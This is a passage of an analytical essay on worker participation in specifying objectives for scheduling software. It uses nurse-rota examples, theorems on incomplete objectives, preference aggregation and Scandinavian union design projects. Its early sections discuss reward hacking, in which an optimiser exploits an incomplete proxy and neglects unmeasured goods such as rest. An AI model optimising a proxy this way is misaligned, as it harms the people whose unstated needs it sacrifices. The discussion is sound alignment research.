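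$$V = \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{r}$$

Because of the square roots, the first units of each matter most. A system whose objective rewards only service gives service all 100 units, for a value of 10. The best split is 50 and 50, which is worth 14.14. Any split of the 100 units that gives some to both is worth more than 10, so the system would worsen almost any starting rota that uses all 100 units.

Now suppose the objective includes rest but gives it a weight of *w* instead of the correct weight, 1, so that the system maximises √s + *w*√r.

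| Weight on rest | Service | Rest | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 13.42 |
| Only rest counts | 0 | 100 | 10.00 |

Leaving rest out causes a loss of 4.14. Giving it half its due weight causes a loss of only 0.73, so in this example naming the missing item matters more than weighting it exactly. This favours asking the nurses, who are likely to notice that rest is missing even if they can't say how much it should count. But the table is symmetrical, so nurses who included only rest in the objective would do as badly as a vendor who included only service.

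The result also depends on the square roots. If a unit of service were always worth 1 and a unit of rest always worth 1.1, the best plan would be all rest. An objective that gave rest half its correct weight would then choose all service, the same plan as an objective that omitted rest. The result depends on the importance of the omitted item too. If rest counted for only a tenth as much as service, leaving it out would lower the total value from 10.05 to 10, which would hardly justify consulting workers. So the case for asking workers what is missing is strongest for things like sleep, where the first few hours matter a great deal.

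### How bad an omission can get

In the ward example the damage stops at 10, because rest can't fall below zero and zero rest has a value of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough lower limit. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually leaves the person below any level of utility she names, whichever attributes the objective mentions and however the machine optimises it.

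A logarithmic model describes a ward closer to this. If the true value is ln *s* + ln *r*, the best split is still 50 and 50, with a value of 7.82. Giving rest half its true weight still lowers the value only slightly, to 7.71. But the value falls without limit as rest approaches zero.

The damage from an incomplete objective may not show at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. When the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, the true value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a wider literature on proxies, in which the gap between a proxy and real quality also widens as optimisation gets stronger. A three-month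 pilot of a scheduler could therefore go well for reasons that have little to do with how well the ward will run in two years.

The theorem applies to every incomplete objective, including those that workers write, which limits how much it helps their case. Nurses might add rest to the objective but forget that patients benefit from seeing the same few faces. If the two conditions hold, optimizing the nurses' longer list would still end in disaster. Under the milder square-root assumptions, a longer list does help. With three equally important items, the best possible value is 17.32, while an objective that includes two of them reaches 14.14 and one that includes a single item reaches 10.

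A hard rule can protect an item that the objective omits by setting a minimum for it. If the ward must give at least 20 units to rest, a system that rewards only service will allocate 80 units to service and 20 to rest, the same split as when rest has half its due weight. A union that can't take part in setting the weights may gain nearly as much from a minimum rest period as it would from taking part.

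Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for a system that partly shares the true aims. They assume a fixed budget of effort and diminishing returns, as in the ward example. If item *i* has true weight *wᵢ* and the evaluation gives it weight *rᵢ*, the system acts as if the weight were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$$

For an item that the evaluation doesn't measure, only the second part remains. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured items never get more than their ideal share and that the total value falls short of the best possible. On the ward, if λ is one half and the evaluation doesn't measure rest, the system again picks 80 and 20.

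One of their corollaries is too strong. It states that a measured item receives less than its ideal effort whenever the evaluation gives it less than its true weight. If service had a weight of 0.9 and rest went unmeasured, this implies that both would get less than their ideal share, which is impossible when the system uses the whole budget.

For an ordinary rota optimiser, λ is effectively 1, since it has only its formula to follow. A language model that has learnt from its training text that nurses need sleep might have a lower λ, in which case an omission would do less harm. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation, but they do not run the experiments.

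Economists had already described most of these problems in people. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that employees shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out that contracts between people are usually incomplete too, and that structures outside the contract support them. A head nurse told to cut spending on agency staff already knows that her colleagues have to sleep, but someone has to think of writing that requirement down for an AI scheduler.

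### Limiting the damage without a complete list

The first of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to forbid the machine to change anything the objective doesn't mention, so that any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. A ward that gives 70 units to service and 20 to rest, and wastes 10, would move to 80 and 20. But if the nurses start with 5 units of rest, they stay at 5, and the value can't rise above 11.98. It is also hard to hold many things constant when nobody has written them down.

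The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the machine could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacted, and the safest course would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume a machine that wastes nothing. The person is then guaranteed an improvement if she names the attributes she currently cares most about, relative to the resources they use, and revises the list before things have changed much. If the machine also leaves unmentioned attributes alone, she can reach the best possible state by repeatedly naming the attributes she cares most and least about at that moment.

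This gives some theoretical support for having nurses review the weights every few months. The reviewer has to notice what has become scarce, and nurses are well placed to do that. But the person in the model sees the whole state of the world and knows exactly what she values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the limits of human reasoning and the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work, and these are most of the difficulty on a ward with thirty nurses.

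Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a third remedy, in which the system treats the written objective as evidence of what its author meant in the situations she had in mind. In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, without considering that there might be lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through the lava. But the training environment had no lava, so rewards with and without a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there. Their robot therefore treats both as possible meanings and goes round the lava.

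A scheduler built this way might be cautious about choosing a rota with far less rest than any its developers had looked at. But it would be inferring the vendor's intentions, so even a perfect inference would give no weight to nurses' sleep if the vendor never cared about it.

### Two nurses and ten good hours

An objective can include everything about each nurse's own shifts and still be one the nurses would reject. A nurse may care that the ward shares out weekends fairly, which she can't express by listing the weekends she wants. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, analyze what happens if the designer also asks about fairness.

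In the standard approach they describe, a designer divides some items among *n* people. Each person reports what the items are worth to her, and the designer maximises the sum of a benchmark objective, *h\**, such as each person's utility. In the participatory approach, the designer also offers a set of possible objectives and asks each person how she would combine them. This gives each person *i* a measure of her own, *vᵢ*, and the designer maximises the sum of those. If *x\** is the standard allocation and *xᶿ* the participatory one, then

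$$\text{loss} = \sum_i h^*(x^*; i) - \sum_i h^*(x^{\theta}; i)$$

$$\text{gain} = \sum_i v_i(x^{\theta}) - \sum_i v_i(x^*)$$

$$\text{individual tradeoff} = \max_i \frac{h^*(x^*; i)}{h^*(x^{\theta}; i)}$$

The loss is how much worse the change makes the outcome by the designer's measure, and the gain is how much better it makes the outcome by the people's own measures. The individual tradeoff is the factor by which the worst-hit person's benchmark score shrinks.

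Shirali and colleagues apply this to people who dislike inequality, using a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. A person's own measure is her utility minus two penalties. One is α times the amount by which others are ahead of her, and the other is β times the amount by which she is ahead of others. Both amounts are averaged over all her colleagues.

Suppose two nurses share 10 desirable hours. Each hour is worth 1.0 to the first nurse and 0.9 to the second, and both have α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. The designer's sum is highest when the first nurse gets all the hours. The participatory objective is highest when the first nurse gets 4.74 hours, which makes the two nurses equally well off. The last row of the table adds a designer who consults nobody and gives each nurse five hours.

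| Allocation | Hours (first, second) | Designer's sum | First nurse's own measure | Second nurse's own measure | Sum of own measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10, 0 | 10 | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Participatory | 4.74, 5.26 | 9.47 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 9.47 |
| Equal hours | 5, 5 | 9.50 | 4.90 | 4.35 | 9.25 |

The participatory objective gains 4.47 and loses 0.53, but it makes the first nurse worse off. Her utility falls by a factor of 2.11, even though it accounts for her dislike of being ahead. If the two nurses voted on whether to adopt the objective, she would have good reason to vote against it.

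Equal hours achieve 95% of the gain without anybody asking the nurses about inequality. As with rest, most of the benefit comes from including fairness in the objective at all, which a competent designer could do unprompted. Consulting the nurses adds evidence that they care about fairness.

The answer is also surprisingly sensitive to the sum of the first nurse's β and the second nurse's α, which determines the outcome. If the sum is 0.05, the first nurse still gets every hour, but at 0.06 the nurses end up equally well off. A survey that measured aversion to inequality with the usual errors could easily lead to the wrong allocation.

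Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the level of inequality aversion, however many people there are. If everyone in a large workforce had the two nurses' aversions, the loss under their formula would be at most two-thirds of the designer's total. If those aversions were a tenth as strong, the limit would be about 10%. They note that strict fairness rules, such as a ban on any allocation that leaves one person envying another's share, have a worst-case loss that approaches the whole total as the group grows.

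The individual tradeoff grows with the number of people, *n*, and in the worst case approaches *n*. If thirty nurses value the good hours almost equally, the standard approach may give them all to the nurse who values them slightly more. Sharing the hours equally leaves her with a thirtieth of what she had, while the total value barely changes. Shirali and colleagues suggest that the original allocation may be at fault, which seems right.

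They also find cases in which the gain is far larger than the loss, but the loss can also be the larger of the two. Suppose an hour is worth only 0.34 to the second nurse. The same aversions still make the two nurses equally well off, but the designer's total falls from 10 to 5.07, while the gain by the nurses' own measures is only 0.07.

### Who sets the menu and who measures the gain

The gain in this model can never be negative, because the participatory allocation is defined as the one that scores highest on the nurses' own measures. The standard allocation is likewise defined as the one that scores highest on the designer's measures, so the calculation can't determine whose measures are right. The model would still show a gain if the nurses had adaptive preferences or were wrong about the effects of long shifts. It also leaves out patients, unless somebody counts them among the *n* people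 or includes their care in the objectives.

The designer also still decides which objectives are available. In the two nurses' case, these are utility and two kinds of inequality, so a nurse cannot express a preference for more staff or no software. Robertson and Salehi made the same criticism of school admissions in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020). Families can rank only existing schools, and a ranked list is a coarse and incomplete statement of what a family needs. Robertson and Salehi still see some use in eliciting preferences, mainly to build trust where people have roughly equal power.

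People have clear opinions about objectives when somebody shows them a list. *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting* (2021) reports experiments on how a city should choose among projects that residents have voted for. Participants ranked five possible objectives. In one experiment, everybody put first either the number of approved projects that each voter gets or whether each voter gets at least one. Two of the three objectives that nobody put first counted the cost of the projects. These rankings are useful to a designer, but the researchers had written all five objectives, and the participants split almost evenly between the top two.

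### Reasons to misreport

Once reports affect the rota, nurses may have a reason to distort them. Suppose neither of the two nurses actually minds inequality. If both say so, the second gets no good hours. If she instead claims an α of 0.06, she gets 5.26 of them. The first nurse could then get them all back by claiming that each hour is worth 2 to her.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Shirali and colleagues note that payments can achieve this if each person pays for the harm that her share causes everyone else. Such payments are standard in auctions but awkward in a hospital, where nurses would be buying their weekends from each other. The paper also describes a simpler payment rule, with a cap on the aversion anyone may report, which limits how much anyone has reason to misstate the worth of an hour. If a nurse's aversion and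 the cap are both 0.05, she has no reason to report less than about 0.67 times or more than about 1.5 times the true worth. If both are 0.3, the range widens to between a sixteenth of the true worth and sixteen times it, so the rule barely limits misreporting.

Without payments, the results are less encouraging. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the common technique of training a system on people's choices between its outputs. They show that a single strategic participant can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. She claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about, and so gains influence over the features she does care about.

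They also prove that with *k* participants, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. In the form they use, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Some methods choose the voter at random, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats this random dictatorship as a key example of a strategyproof rule. If the hospital picked one nurse at random and used her weights, no nurse would have a reason to lie, but the other twenty-nine might object that their weights were ignored.

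Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a more promising idea, which is to estimate each person's weights separately and use the median weight for each feature. A nurse who already wants more weight on weekends than the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. But their guarantee assumes that the system can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. A rota can't do this, because each extra hour of rest takes away an hour of service.

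All these theorems show that people can benefit from lying, or how much might have to be given up to prevent it, but not that nurses would lie. People who have to work together every week may well be more honest than the theory assumes.

### Arrow's theorem

A group of nurses may have inconsistent priorities even if each nurse reports their own honestly. Suppose three nurses rank free weekends, longer rest and stable teams. The first puts weekends first, then rest, then teams. The second puts rest first, then teams, then weekends. The third puts teams first, then weekends, then rest. Majority voting gives no top priority, because two of the three prefer weekends to rest, two prefer rest to teams, and two prefer teams to weekends.

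The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out four conditions that one might expect any method of combining rankings to meet:

- It works for any coherent set of individual rankings.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's strict preferences always decide the result.
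- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are three or more options, no method meets all four conditions, according to Eric Maskin's lecture slides for ICMS, a mathematics centre in Edinburgh, so every method in use violates at least one. The Borda rule, which the WeBuildAI project used to combine people's judgements, violates the last condition, so whoever adds an option can change which of the others ranks highest. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) surveys similar failures in the training of language models, where developers reduce many people's judgements to a single score.

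The theorem still allows some ways of combining preferences. It applies to rankings, and Shirali and colleagues avoid it by adding up how strongly people feel. Their method requires somebody to compare what an hour is worth to one nurse with what it is worth to another, and nurses have reason to exaggerate when they report this. Majority voting also works well when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those nearer to her own ideal. This would probably be true of nurses voting on the minimum number of hours between shifts, in which case the median nurse's choice would beat every other.

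Arrow's theorem also applies to a committee of designers who rank the same options. A vendor who writes the objective alone violates the theorem's condition against dictatorship, even if it meets the others. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for leaving the objective to the vendor.

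## The Scandinavian union projects, 1970 to the 1990s

In the models, workers already have an objective to report. The Scandinavian union projects give some idea of what workers ask for when they have time, outside help and some bargaining power, and what then happens to their requests. None involved a learned system, so the workers wrote requirements for programs, contracts and the organisation of work. But somebody still had to decide what each system was for, and management had usually done so before the workers heard about it.

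This section describes who took part in each project, how much power they had, what they specified, what came of it, and what was measured afterwards, which was usually little.

### The metalworkers and the data agreements

Norwegian unions and employers ran joint experiments in industrial democracy during the 1960s. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, NJMF, decided to start its own research. The project ran from January 1971 to 1973, and its best-known researcher was the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard.

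By Ehn's account, the original plan was conventional. Two researchers and two members of the union's staff would study a few planning and control systems, survey the union's goals and turn the results into demands. Local unions at four workplaces would act as reference groups. But the union members involved could not apply the findings to their daily work. Managers had been discussing for decades what they wanted from planning systems, while the union had hardly discussed the question and had no settled goals for a survey to collect. The same problem could affect any method that asks people for their preferences and converts the answers into weights.

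The researchers then switched to helping the local unions with problems the unions chose. Groups of union members at each workplace met for two or three hours at least twice a week. They began with practical problems familiar to everyone on the shop floor, and learned about planning and data processing as they went. One group evaluated the company's planning systems, including an online production information system that was still under development. Others assessed how workers had taken part in planning a new plant, proposed a new layout for one of the main assembly lines, and drafted a programme of action for the local union. The groups could put demands to management but had no power to decide anything.

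The main result was a new kind of contract, the data agreement. A local union signed the first one at the beginning of 1974, and the national federations of unions and employers signed a national one in April 1975. Under the national agreement, management had to inform shop stewards about new systems early enough for them to respond "before the management puts its decisions into effect". It had to use "a language that can be understood by nonspecialists" and give them all the documentation on software and hardware. Unions could also appoint data shop stewards, who specialised in computer systems. These clauses constrain how management introduces a system but leave the decision with management. None of the clauses Ehn quotes sets an aim for a system or requires a feature.

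Many local agreements and data shop stewards followed. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, also count textbooks and training programmes among the results. Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977 gave workers a right to information about the systems that planned their work, though Bjerknes and Bratteteig trace it to the earlier joint experiments. They don't say how many systems the agreements changed, and without that we can't judge whether the workers' requirements were any good.

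### A railway workshop that stopped a planning system

In DEMOS, a Swedish project that ran from 1975 to 1979, researchers in computing, sociology, economics and engineering worked with unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. Ehn describes the repair shop case in the most detail, and it has a lot in common with current disputes over scheduling software.

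In 1974 the State Railway told the union that it would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR in several workshops. Management's project groups interviewed repair workers about how they did their jobs, broke the answers down into small steps, and combined these with a database of work measurements from several big companies. The system used this information to generate instructions for the repair workers that set the order, timing and tools for each step, including steps as small as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin.

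Each of management's project groups included at least one union representative. This achieved little because the groups discussed technical matters and never got to how the workshop should plan its work. In March 1976 the union set up its own group of 14 people. It initially asked the DEMOS researchers only to check the system's timings for each task. In the discussions that followed, they agreed that the timings mattered less than the loss of skill the system would cause if it worked as intended.

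It is hard to tell how far the workers reached that view themselves, because according to Bjerknes and Bratteteig, the DEMOS researchers started from the assumption that computers contribute to deskilling.

The group also identified problems unrelated to computers. Repair workers spent too much time looking for tools and spare parts, which a study timing individual repair tasks could easily miss. Work on the engines proceeded unevenly, and draughts and awkward working positions were damaging people's health. The workers thought that the recent change from piecework to fixed monthly wages had improved solidarity and the quality of repairs.

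The union demanded that the railway stop ISA-KLAR until the two sides had agreed how to regulate it. The national union supported the demand, and management accepted it. Two planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician, then worked out an alternative. Every repair worker would learn the whole job, from dismantling to final installation, and teams would plan their own work. A technical specialist who reviewed the proposals made only minor adjustments.

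In May 1978 the union turned this experience into a list of demands for local agreements. The table gives some of them.

| Demand | What kind of requirement it is |
|---|---|
| Rationalisation must "not reduce the requirements for skilled repair personnel" | A constraint on the result |
| No "work measurement of individuals or groups" | A constraint on what the system may record |
| Repair and maintenance stay within the company | A constraint on management |
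| The union approves the design methods | A constraint on the design process |
| Design studies cover employment, the work environment and work organisation as well as costs | An addition to the aims |
| The union can run its own investigation, and its cost counts as part of the investment | A condition for taking part |

Only one of the eleven demands Ehn lists widens what a design study has to consider, and it doesn't specify how heavily to weigh employment against cost. None of the demands describes a software feature. This was probably sensible for a union that didn't trust whoever would set the priorities, because it is much easier to check whether a system measures individuals than whether its designers gave enough weight to skill.

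The union's position was weaker than the outcome suggests. Sweden's Joint Regulation Act, in force from 1977, made employers negotiate over major changes but let them decide alone if the talks failed. Ehn and his colleagues did not evaluate the long-term effects at Örebro. A 1988 report from a later democratisation project at the railway attributed the outcome to the union's perspective, the collective agreement on computer systems and a real dialogue with management. But the workshop also had a new managing director, whose ideas about efficient organisation largely matched the union's and who might have made many of the same changes without DEMOS.

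The Danish project DUE, from 1977 to 1980, focused on building unions' knowledge of computers. It led to a one-week course for shop stewards and other interested workers. Kyng (1996), who worked on DUE and UTOPIA, reports in *Users and computers* that 300 to 500 people attended each year for 13 years. Bødker (1996), in *Creating Conditions for Participation*, adds that participants spent much of the week in groups, working out what their local unions could do immediately. The attendance suggests that unions found the course useful, but it doesn't show how often those plans succeeded.

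### UTOPIA and the newspaper page

The researchers had learned that even a union with a good agreement could choose only from what vendors sold. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started UTOPIA in 1981 to try to design an alternative, because newspapers were about to move page make-up and image processing from the workbench to the screen.

Five union members, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus, worked with researchers in computing and social science. Graphic workers' unions in four countries followed the work through a reference group. The workers therefore had far more influence inside the project than the union representatives at Örebro had in management's groups. But they worked in a laboratory and had no authority over any newspaper.

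The project aimed for high-quality graphic products, skilled work and a democratic organisation of work. To turn these aims into requirements, the group acted out the future job with mock-ups. In *Co-operative Design*, a talk from 2000, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues list wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus and colour slides that stood in for the screen. One series of pictures showed the steps of cropping a photograph. The group could also rearrange waxed cards to try out different ways of dividing up the work, so the exercise covered jobs as well as software.

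The result was a requirements specification for Liber, a state-owned Swedish publishing company. Liber was running a project worth about $10 million to build a text and image system called TIPS. Bjerknes and Bratteteig say more about how the group arrived at the specification than about what it contained, but they describe the principle behind it, which the researchers called the tool perspective. Under this principle, a computer should be a tool that the skilled worker controls, and using it should take professional skill.

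As a design aim, that principle also limits who can do the job. Göransdotter (2024), a design historian, writes that the union feared employers wanted layout tools that almost anyone could use, which would devalue its members' skills and lower their wages. In effect, the union sought to keep unskilled workers out of the trade by having tools designed for experts.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig give the example of the perforator typists, women who typed up what journalists had written. One of UTOPIA's own reports argued that the new technology could improve their jobs by giving them some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it difficult to see any effect of this idea in the work agreements the project approved. They conclude that UTOPIA supported graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men. The specification was probably quite faithful to the graphic workers'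 interests and their idea of a good page, but less faithful to the interests of everyone affected.

Accounts differ on how far TIPS was used. Bjerknes and Bratteteig say that several newspapers tested a pilot version, but that the vendor ran short of capital and nobody adopted the system. Bødker and colleagues describe a pilot tool "built and used at Aftonbladet", a Stockholm newspaper, and say that the project studied the image system in real production there. Most likely the image-processing part ran at Aftonbladet as a pilot, and the finished commercial product never appeared.

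*The Collective Resource Approach* (Kraft and Bansler, 1992) gives a further reason for disappointment. UTOPIA's members were supposed to help Aftonbladet decide how to organise the work and train people when Liber installed the system. Management refused to cooperate, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. Aftonbladet bought the technology and abandoned the new way of working. The workers had designed the software and the jobs to fit together, but nothing obliged the newspaper to adopt both. The outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether the requirements were good.

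Nobody seems to have compared the pages made with the system, or the time they took, with other pages. The available figures cover only publicity, and sources differ on them. Göransdotter says the union printed 45,000 copies of the final report, while Kyng says 70,000. Bødker and colleagues consider the design methods and the knowledge union members gained more important results than the pilot. They think the members came to understand the new technology at least as well as their employers did. Kyng adds that the Nordic employers' association thought UTOPIA so successful for the unions that it decided to copy the project to make employers less dependent on vendors.

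Looking back on the early 1980s, Bødker and colleagues acknowledge that production didn't change, productivity didn't benefit and work did not really become more rewarding. By 2000 they thought production had changed in the direction the unions had suggested, with strong support from top management. The workers may have had good ideas about their jobs twenty years early, or managers may have reached similar ideas for their own reasons.

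### Florence and the nurses

Florence, which ran from 1984 to 1987, applied the approach to hospital nursing. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who worked on it, chose nursing because it is a mostly female profession, is not factory work, and depends on cooperation with other professions. They also worried that large computer manufacturers would gain too much influence over workplaces.

The project set an unusually explicit standard of success, which was to judge a system by its benefit to the people who used it, not to the organisation as a whole. The researchers wanted to build on nurses' professional language and skills, and to test the results in real work. They planned to involve at least two wards, so that one ward's habits wouldn't determine the design. They soon found that they couldn't consider nurses alone, and the project group came to include doctors and nursing assistants.

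The group built two prototypes and a pilot system. The hospital kept using the pilot after the project formally ended, which is better evidence than anything from UTOPIA that a system made with workers was useful to them. Bjerknes and Bratteteig published an evaluation of it in 1988. In a later account, they concluded that developers can build a system for a profession even though its members' workplaces are organised differently, but that each application has to fit the organisation and physical layout of the place that uses it. If so, requirements that suit one ward may not suit another, and a hospital can't simply collect them once and apply them everywhere.

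Bjerknes and Bratteteig also found that the pilot would have been more useful if it had connected to the hospital's other systems. Because they helped design the system they were evaluating, this criticism is more persuasive than their praise. Focusing on the daily work of particular wards made the researchers attentive to local needs but less so to coordination with everyone else. This suggests that local participation can also leave things out, especially those that matter mostly to people elsewhere.

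Bjerknes and Bratteteig deny that their Florence project promoted workplace democracy, because it concentrated on one profession and on particular work situations rather than on the hospital as a whole. Their next project, FIRE, began in 1992 and looked at how to redesign systems so that they work together for everyone who uses them. One of its main conclusions was that contracts should regulate systems development and guarantee each group a voice, which is close to what the Norwegian metalworkers had done twenty years earlier. But they noticed that FIRE seemed to give more weight to the organisation's overall goals than to particular jobs, and they warn that seeking a solution acceptable to everybody can easily end up supporting management.

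### AT, with the managers included

In the AT project, which started in 1990, researchers from Aarhus University worked with the local branch of the Danish labour inspectorate, which checks health and safety in companies. Between 40 and 50 people took part, including inspectors, secretaries, administrative staff and managers. Unlike the earlier projects, AT was meant to help the whole organisation as well as groups within it.

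The researchers tried to limit managers' influence on the discussions. They asked managers to stay away from an initial half-day workshop because, in their experience, staff were reluctant to criticise in front of them. Managers did join a three-day seminar with ten participants from the office, but they got no special speaking time and played the same planning games as everyone else. These arrangements depended on the managers' agreement. When a new manager arrived who had no previous relationship with the researchers, Bødker regretted that the roles were not more clearly defined.

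After the seminar, the researchers wrote a proposal on the branch's behalf to replace its mainframe terminals with a network of personal workstations. Headquarters instead decided to buy PCs, which the researchers had not wanted and knew less well. The researchers considered giving up but stayed on, largely as consultants, and helped one group of inspectors and secretaries adapt its word processor and standard documents.

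People in the branch also disagreed about its objective. Bødker asks whether the purpose of labour inspection is to make as many claims as possible against companies, or to cooperate with them over the long term to improve working conditions. Managers cared a great deal about efficient inspections, and most inspectors cared more about quality. Managers had wanted the central computer system, VIRK, to record visits and correspondence, while inspectors and secretaries asked for tools for doing the work. During the project, control became more centralised and the branch increasingly accounted for its work in numbers. A count of claims is an obvious proxy for safer workplaces, and participation in designing the office software didn't stop the organisation from relying more on such counts.

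The secretaries had particular reason to worry. They had typed the inspectors' letters and looked after the files, but once the PCs arrived the inspectors did both. According to the secretaries, the inspectors filed less carefully, which could make documents hard to find years later. Most of the secretaries were afraid of losing their jobs, but they expressed this as individual frustration rather than as a common demand. Being allowed to take part also gave some employees an advantage over their colleagues, because the group that worked most closely with the researchers got the first PCs and a lot of attention.

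When the researchers left, two inspectors had official responsibility for adapting the software, with help from a temporary programmer. Staff were proud of their own approach to word processing and had forgotten that it came from the project. Bødker points out that a successful departure is hardly visible because the methods have become part of ordinary work, but a project with no lasting effect would be just as hard to see. Bødker and colleagues later admitted that they had occasionally worked with one group without much concern for its relations with other groups, and that a friendly atmosphere can be seductive "until the real power issues show up".

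### The dispute over results

By the early 1990s the collective resource approach had admirers in many countries, but Kraft and Bansler argued that it had not greatly affected daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces and that neither employers nor national unions had widely accepted it.

They relied on Danish research as well as the trouble at Aftonbladet. In four case studies of new technology, Clausen and Lorentzen found that local unions were mostly defensive and concentrated on the number of jobs. Clausen and Jensen found that local unions lacked time and knowledge, that union officials gave technology a low priority, and that workers often joined in only after management had made the important decisions. Much of the effort came from one or two enthusiasts and didn't last.

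Kraft and Bansler's explanation was that the national unions had too much to lose. For almost a century, unions and employers had settled conflicts through central negotiation and joint committees. Under the Danish agreement, an employer had to announce a new technology and listen to objections, but could then go ahead. Unions relied on good relations with employers to influence decisions informally, and local projects that openly challenged management put those relations at risk.

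Kyng (1994) replied in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism*, and Bansler and Kraft (1994) answered in the same issue of the journal with *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order*. By their account, Kyng objected that they had misrepresented researchers who had always understood the limits of their strategy, and that the approach had since moved on. As proof, Kyng quoted a 1987 admission that a local union can't really compete with management. Bansler and Kraft pointed out that the same passage begins by calling the strategy "workable and most useful". They also complained that Kyng treated the criticisms as their private opinions, when Danish researchers had reached many of the same conclusions.

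Bansler and Kraft conceded one mistake. They had written that national unions and employers' organisations paid for the early projects, when the money came from governments. But they then quoted Kyng's recollection that the Danish union confederation had unofficially told the funding council its membership would change if the council refused one project a grant.

They mainly argued that each generation of projects had focused less on power at work and more on design methods, while still using the language of democracy. They wrote that better tools for a few workers are worth having but don't determine how fast people have to work or whether they will have jobs.

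Kyng accepted much of this in a 1996 overview. He wrote that UTOPIA's strategy of designing alternatives "basically failed in the implementation phase" because the necessary national support never came, and that conditions in Scandinavia had worsened since the late 1980s. He still claimed some achievements, including the agreements and courses, proof that alternatives were possible, and a change in how unions saw technology. Unions had once left technical questions to management, assuming each had one best answer, but now treated them as possible conflicts, like wages. More than twenty years later, Bødker and Kyng were not convinced that participatory design could meet the challenges posed by companies like Facebook and Uber, and they wanted it to help people influence "big issues" again.

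So the two sides disagreed more about what counts as success than about what had happened. Kraft and Bansler seem to have been right about how far the approach spread. But most of the Danish research they cite concerns unions' bargaining power over technology that management introduced, so it provides very little evidence about whether workers wrote good specifications when they got the chance.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig conclude that user participation had a limited effect on democracy in working life, though it may have strengthened workers' control over their own work. Their conclusion deserves particular weight because they were partly judging their own projects. They found it very difficult to introduce technology against management's will, whatever a project's politics. They consider NJMF one of the better models because it combined local action with a national strategy.

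### Evaluation by the people who took part

Most of the evidence about these projects comes from the people who ran them, including Ehn, Kyng, Bødker, Bjerknes and Bratteteig. They sided with the workers from the start. They report failures openly, which makes their accounts more believable, but they also decided what to record.

Researchers in participatory design still rarely measured outcomes after the union projects ended. In *Evaluation in participatory design* (2016), Bossen, Dindler and Iversen searched all the Participatory Design Conference papers from 1990 to 2014, and special issues of journals, for systematic and explicit evaluations. They collected 143 papers and judged 66 relevant, but only 17 evaluated the field's central aims, which they list as mutual learning, empowerment, democracy and workplace quality. They found that formal evaluations of these aims were rare, usually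 gave few details of their methods, and were led by researchers instead of participants. None of the four aims is the quality of the specification, so even a thorough evaluation of them might not show whether workers had specified a better system than designers would have.

Bratteteig and Wagner (2016), in *What is a participatory design result?*, come closer by asking whether users recognise their contribution in a project's results. Aftonbladet's graphic workers might have recognised theirs in the image software but not in the way the newspaper organised their jobs. Users' answers help show whether participation affected the product, but people can also recognise their contribution in a bad design.

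The repair workers at Örebro produced a plan that a technical specialist hardly changed, and the nurses' system stayed in use after its designers had gone. Either case is enough to show that workers can help produce a sound specification. The cases also show that workers notice requirements that others overlook, such as the missing tools. But they don't show that specifications made with workers are more faithful, because none of these projects compared one with a specification made without them.

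Even a good result would have been hard to interpret, because these workers also had unusually committed designers. One of Kyng's design principles is that designers should spend at least a year or two getting to know a new field before they design anything. Designers who did that without sharing any decisions with workers might still produce a much better specification than the usual vendor. The railway had planned ISA-KLAR for several workshops, which might have offered a chance to find out. If one of them had kept the system, somebody could have compared its repair times, faults and sick leave with those at Örebro.

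## Statistics and workplace experiments on participation before machine learning

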